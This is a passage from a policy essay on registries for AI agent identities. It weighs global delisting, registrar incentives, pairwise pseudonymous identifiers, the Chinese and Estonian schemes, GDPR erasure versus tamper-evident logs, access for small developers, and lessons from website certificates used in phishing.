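The best argument for worldwide delisting is that some reasons for delisting apply in every country. If a thief has the billing agent's key, insurers everywhere should reject it, because a thief blocked in only one country could still use the key in others. The best argument against is that governments disagree about what agents may do, and one of them could use the registry to silence a foreign news service or disable a rival's agents.

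A registry should suspend an agent everywhere if its key is stolen or its identity is false. If a government bans an agent for some other reason, the registry could add a signed note naming the court and the country, and relying parties elsewhere could decide whether to follow the ban. Some courts may insist on full removal anyway, so the registry should at least publish every order it is allowed to disclose.

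Nobody can revoke a single identity in Drake's design, but a court could force the governance authority to drop the agent's registrar, which would also cut off the registrar's other agents. Drake presents it as a protection that one agent can't be singled out. However, a determined government might accept the wider damage, and the billing firm would then suffer for what a stranger's agent had done.

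### Can a registry refuse the people who pay it?

Suppose a registrar charges $50 a year for an entry. It loses $50 if it refuses an impostor, but nothing if it accepts one and nobody notices. Suppose it must also forfeit $10,000 for each impostor that someone discovers, and that 5% are discovered. Accepting an impostor then costs it $500 on average, so refusal makes financial sense. A non-refundable fee for the check would also help, because the registrar would earn that fee whatever it decided.

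A registry needs both the authority to reject filings and enough money to investigate them. Until March 2024, the UK's company register, Companies House, had to accept most correctly completed filings even if it suspected they were false. Parliament then gave it the power to question and reject them, and the government raised the fee for registering a company online from £12 to £50, partly to pay for the extra work.

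A registry should not have complete freedom to refuse applicants. If most insurers require an entry, a registry can put a small billing firm out of business by turning it away. The registry should therefore accept anyone who meets its published criteria and give written reasons when it refuses. Drake wants a basic identity to be free and registrars to charge for readable names. This would reduce the harm to small operators but leave less money for checks.

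### One root or many?

Drake argues that a registry tied to hardware needs a single index, because otherwise the same chip could support a second identity in a competing registry. A single index also gives victims one place to look. But whoever captures it controls every entry, and its mistakes are hard to escape. In Drake's design, even the governance authority cannot release a chip that a registrar has assigned to the wrong identity.

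With several roots, an operator can leave a bad one, and no single government can control them all. But fraudsters will look for the laxest root, as described earlier. Browser makers reduce this problem by setting minimum rules for every certificate authority they trust and removing authorities that repeatedly break the rules.

The web's arrangement seems the better starting point for agents. Many registrars could compete under common rules, and a few large relying parties could each publish a list of the registrars they accept. A single index would be justified only for things that must be unique, such as Drake's chips. The relying parties would still have considerable power, so a registrar they remove from their lists should be able to ask an independent panel for a prompt review.

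### Which powers to separate

| Power | Who could hold it | Who should not also hold it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit an agent | Competing registrars that follow published criteria | The appeals panel | The panel would be reviewing its own refusals |
| Check the facts | The registrar, or a specialist it hires | The agent's operator, or the registry's auditor | The operator would be vouching for itself, and the auditor would be examining its own work |
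| Suspend an entry | The registrar that issued it, for a few days at a time | A competitor of the operator, or the appeals panel | A competitor gains from a false alarm, and the panel could not fairly review its own order |
| Hear appeals | An independent panel that can restore an entry within days | Anyone who admits, checks or suspends agents | People are reluctant to find that they made a mistake |
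| Audit the registry | An auditor that relying parties or a regulator appoint | The registry, or anyone it pays directly | The auditor could lose income by reporting a failure |

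## What would verification cost in privacy and access?

An identifier that lets an insurer recognise the hospital's billing agent would also let websites recognise a private person's agent wherever it goes. The hospital has little reason to mind, because it wants insurers to know its agent and its name is already public. Someone whose agent orders medicine and looks for jobs would lose much more privacy.

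### How separate records become one profile

*What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) contrasts two things a company might learn about somebody: that they visited several airline websites, or that they told an agent to find a flight that suits their medical condition, fits their budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An agent's requests can reveal this much because the agent has to describe what it is looking for.

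In this invented example, a nurse called Lena Ortiz uses one agent for all her errands:

| Service | What its record contains | One identifier everywhere | A different identifier for each service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | Insulin, delivered to Lena Ortiz | ag-7719 | r2k8 |
| Job board | Nursing jobs in Denver, hidden from her current employer | ag-7719 | m5t1 |
| Rental site | One-bedroom flat in Denver, up to $1,400 a month | ag-7719 | x9c4 |

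Only the pharmacy knows Lena Ortiz's name. But if all three companies sell their records to the same data broker, the broker can use ag-7719 to match the records and learn that she probably has diabetes, wants to leave her job and can pay $1,400 in rent. Chan and colleagues compare this to the cookies that track people across websites. They add that advertisers and political campaigns could try to influence an agent once they recognised it.

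### Pairwise identifiers

The last column of the table shows the usual remedy, pairwise pseudonymous identifiers. A-SIT, an Austrian information security centre, explains that the user has a different pseudonym for each service. Hadfield and colleagues base their proposal for agent IDs on these identifiers.

A registry can give an agent a different identifier for each service by joining a secret key, the agent's internal number and the service's name, and hashing the result. For example, a pharmacy might get r2k8 on every visit, so it can recognise a returning customer, while a job board gets m5t1. Without the secret key, neither company can work out that both identifiers belong to the same agent.

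Lena's agent could still give her away in other ways:

- **Keys and credentials:** if the agent signs with the same key everywhere, its public key identifies it as well as ag-7719 did. It needs a separate key and separately signed credentials for each service.
- **Other details:** *A Brief Note on Cryptographic Pseudonyms for Anonymous Credentials* (2025) points out that a pseudonym gives no privacy to someone who also sends their real name or a unique ID number. A reused email address or card number would have much the same effect.
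- **Inference:** Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, found that AI agents could identify people by combining scattered details with public evidence, sometimes in the course of harmless tasks.
- **The registry:** if every service asks the registry about the agent on each visit, the registry can build the profile itself. The status lists described earlier would avoid this, but each pairwise identifier would need its own place in the list.

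Pairwise identifiers therefore prevent cheap, automatic matching of records, but they won't stop a determined investigator.

They also make misconduct harder to track. If the rental site bans x9c4 for fraud, the job board cannot tell that m5t1 is the same agent. Only the registry can connect the two and revoke both. For a hospital's billing agent, a single public identifier makes more sense, because insurers benefit from sharing warnings and the hospital loses little privacy.

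### Who can still reveal the person

Somebody has to keep a record of which person is behind each pseudonym, or a victim of fraud would have nobody to sue. In Hadfield and colleagues' proposal, a third-party registry or a neutral escrow holds this record and discloses it through due process of law if the agent causes harm. But if only one organization holds all the records, a single break-in or corrupt employee could expose everyone in them.

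He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe a Chinese national system that divides the link between two government bodies:

1. A person proves their identity once, including a face check, to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The service gives the State Information Center a reference number that stands for the person, but not their name.
2. The Center records which agents belong to that reference number.
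3. To trace an agent, a legal authority first compels the Center to hand over the reference number.
4. It then compels the Ministry to turn the number into a name.

A thief who broke into either body's records would get only half of the link. But both bodies belong to the same state, and only law and procedure stop an official from improperly demanding both halves. The system does not tell people when someone has traced them. Each body can log its own step, but no overseer can currently combine the two logs to check a whole trace, because that would require access to both halves.

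He and colleagues acknowledge all these limits. Protection would be stronger under a cryptographic scheme that required, say, three of five parties to cooperate before anyone could learn the name, although the state might appoint all five. The researchers work for organisations that built and run the system. They wrote before its planned launch in the third quarter of 2026, so they had no figures on how often authorities trace people.

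The Chinese design also doesn't solve the problem in Lena's example. The services can't see the reference number, but the agent has the same public address everywhere, so the pharmacy and the job board could still match their records. The State Information Center can also see all of one person's agents together.

### Could agent IDs become a tool of mass control?

Some critics fear that certifying personal agents could expose their users' private information. To certify that an agent is safe, an institution would have to examine its model, its instructions and what it remembers about its user. Those memories could include the user's illnesses, travel and relationships, all in one place and ready for instant analysis. Independent courts and civil oversight might restrain the institution in a liberal democracy, but most people do not live in one. These critics would require agent IDs only for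 companies and governments. A personal agent would show at most a user account and perhaps the model version, and anything more would require a court order.

Identifying an agent does not require reading its memory. A registry could hold a public key and a sealed link to the responsible person without having access to any prompts. Chan and colleagues do consider a certifier that reads an agent's whole history, but they recognise the privacy problem and suggest testing the agent's behaviour instead. An ID can also reduce what people disclose. *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Estonia wants to spare people from handing a bot their entire digital identity. If personal agents were exempt from identification, a scammer could claim to be running one.

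This reply answers the objection to one design, but a government can change that design later. He and colleagues warn that authorities allowed to trace agents for serious crimes could start tracing them for minor offences and routine surveillance. Joining the Chinese system is voluntary for now, but pressure to join will grow as more services require proof of registration. The State Information Center can also block all of a person's agents when an authorised agency asks, and the paper leaves open how that person could appeal. I think the critics are right that a country without independent courts should not build such a system, and He and colleagues' own test leads to the same conclusion.

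Estonia is moving in the opposite direction from the critics' proposal. On 12 November, its cabinet approved a narrower bill based on the plan described earlier, according to *Estonia’s Code for AI* (Teige, 2026). *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (Daily Baltic, 2026) reports that at first only individuals, not companies, could register, with one agent each. Authorities could look up on whose behalf an agent was acting. Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government, called the October draft contradictory and potentially dangerous. It warned that a weakly secured agent with broad powers could lower the security of the whole system.

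### Permanent logs and the right to erasure

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that a company erase their personal data in certain cases, such as when the company no longer needs the data. This can conflict with tamper-evident logs, which are designed to stop anyone from removing entries unnoticed. But a company can refuse erasure while the law requires it to keep the data or while it needs the data for a legal claim, so the billing firm could keep its entry for the $4,100 claim during a dispute with the insurer. It is less clear what should happen after the dispute, because a permanent log keeps the entry indefinitely.

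The usual remedy is to store the entry in an ordinary database and put only its hash in the permanent log. In the eight-entry tree described earlier, the firm could delete entry 5 and leave h5 in place, and the inclusion proofs for the other seven entries would still work. This has several limits:

- **Guessing:** if someone knows everything in an entry except a six-digit patient number, there are only a million possibilities, and an ordinary laptop can hash them all in seconds. The firm can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and deleting that number with the entry.
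- **Copies:** the insurer, an auditor or a backup may still have the entry and its random number. The hash would then confirm that the copy is genuine.
- **Surrounding data:** a log may still show the time, the agent and the type of event. Regular contact with a cancer clinic is revealing even without a diagnosis.
- **Legal status:** a hash can itself be personal data. In 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that coded data may be personal for a company that can identify the people concerned, but not for a recipient with no realistic way to do so. A witness might therefore be free to keep a hash that the billing firm has to treat as personal data.
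- **Lost evidence:** after the deletion, an auditor can tell that entry 5 existed but not what it said. An operator could pass off the removal of embarrassing records as privacy requests. A signed note of each deletion, with the date and legal reason but no name, would at least let an auditor investigate a suspicious cluster.

Auditors add to the problem because they need to see confidential records. To judge whether $4,100 was the right charge, an auditor has to read the patient's treatment record, not just its hash. California will require registered auditors to keep their documents for ten years, which could be longer than the hospital keeps its own copy. An auditor could avoid holding copies by reading the files only at the hospital, but this has the same drawback as the on-site rule in Illinois.

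### Who would be shut out

Someone who runs an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on their own computer has no outside operator to issue an ID. Chan and colleagues warn that such users could lose access to services or have to move to a commercial operator. They suggest copying Let's Encrypt, which issues free website certificates automatically. Its certificates are common on ordinary websites. In the *PhiShark2026* sample (Çolhak, Demirkıran and colleagues, 2026), 38.3% of scans of apparently harmless sites, excluding pages on free hosting services, found one. But Let's Encrypt is cheap to run because software can check who controls a domain, whereas checking a legal identity or auditing an agent usually takes human work.

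For small developers, an audit would probably cost more than registration. A hypothetical $20,000 audit would add two cents to each claim for a firm that files a million claims a year, but $20 for a firm that files a thousand. Most registration fees are still undecided. Even a free registry could favour large firms if insurers accepted only audited agents.

The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity. A pseudonym does not help them, because the registry still has to establish who they are before it can issue one. A relative or charity could register an agent on their behalf, but would then have to answer for what the agent did.

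These exclusions would matter much more if large websites admitted only registered agents. Flanagan mentions people who use an agent to navigate websites because of a disability, and a ban on unregistered agents could shut them out. Websites also have commercial reasons to keep agents out, since agents that compare prices and never see advertisements threaten their income. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, accusing it of disguising its shopping agent as an ordinary browser. Perplexity argued that an agent should have the same access as the user it works for. If agents have to identify themselves, shops can use that information to block both fraudsters and honest agents that reduce their sales.

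Chan and colleagues would let services slow down agents without IDs but not refuse them. Hadfield and colleagues would make the requirements stricter for more consequential actions, just as people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. The rental site could then let any agent read its listings and ask for an ID only when someone wants to sign a lease. This seems better than one requirement for the whole web because it leaves most everyday uses open.

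### Agents that avoid registration

A criminal may not register, or may register under someone else's name. Hadfield and colleagues also worry about AI systems with no human principal that run on poorly monitored computers, where nobody would register them. According to He and colleagues, a black market in verified identities is likely, because every real-name scheme has produced one. In the Chinese system, a person who sold their identity would need to pass the face check only once to link any number of agents.

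Website certificates show how little a verified name can prove. Anderson reports in *49% of All Phishing Sites Have SSL Certificates and Display Green Padlock* that the share of phishing sites with certificates rose from about 5% in late 2016 to 49% two years later. It was about 84% by the end of 2020, according to Mimecast's *Encryption Is No Longer the Hallmark of A Secure Webpage*. In 2023, Google said that nearly all phishing sites used encrypted connections, which require a certificate.

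Most of these certificates were probably accurate, because a fraudster can own the domain of a fake bank. PhishLabs analyzed attacks on two popular brands and found that phishers had registered the domains themselves for nearly three-quarters of the sites with certificates. Most of the others were legitimate sites that someone had hacked.

The rise shows that a certificate is almost no evidence that a site is honest. It doesn't show that certificates encourage fraud, because it partly reflects the spread of encryption across the whole web. Even knowing who issued the certificate helps little. Let's Encrypt certificates appeared in 68.0% of Çolhak and colleagues' phishing scans, against 38.3% of the harmless ones. If 1% of the sites a filter examines are phishing sites, learning that a site uses Let's Encrypt raises the probability that it is a phishing site only to about 1.8%.

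People may still trust the label. In Google's 2021 research, only 11% of participants correctly understood the browser's padlock icon, according to Vumetric's *Google Chrome will lose the “lock” icon for HTTPS-secured sites* (2023). A "verified agent" badge would probably cause the same confusion, so it would be safer to display what the registry checked, such as "company name confirmed".

Checking the company behind an agent is a stronger test than checking its domain, but a front company can still pass it. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll set up a company in Kentucky called Stripe, Inc, the same name as the well-known payment firm. He then obtained the stricter kind of certificate, which confirms a company's legal identity, and every fact on it was true.

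### What a registry can still do against them

An insurer that already knows the hospital's registered key can still reject an impostor, no matter how convincing the impostor's name is. A registry is less useful when the insurer has never dealt with either party.

Verification can also limit the damage from one false identity. If one person links 4,000 agents, registry staff can ask why. *A Brief Note on Cryptographic Pseudonyms for Anonymous Credentials* describes pseudonyms that restrict each person to a few accounts per platform without revealing who they are. If a crime comes to light, the person who lent their name may lead investigators to whoever paid them. It would also help if companies that rent out AI chips or open bank accounts turned away AI systems with no principal to answer for them.

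Relying parties can do the most against fraud by treating new entries cautiously. Suppose a fraudster spends $500 on a front company and files ten false claims for $4,100 each before anyone notices. An insurer that pays immediately loses $41,000, while one that holds payments to newly registered agents for 30 days loses nothing if the fraud comes to light in that time, and the fraudster loses the $500. Honest newcomers also have to wait a month for their money, which is harder for a small billing firm than a large one.
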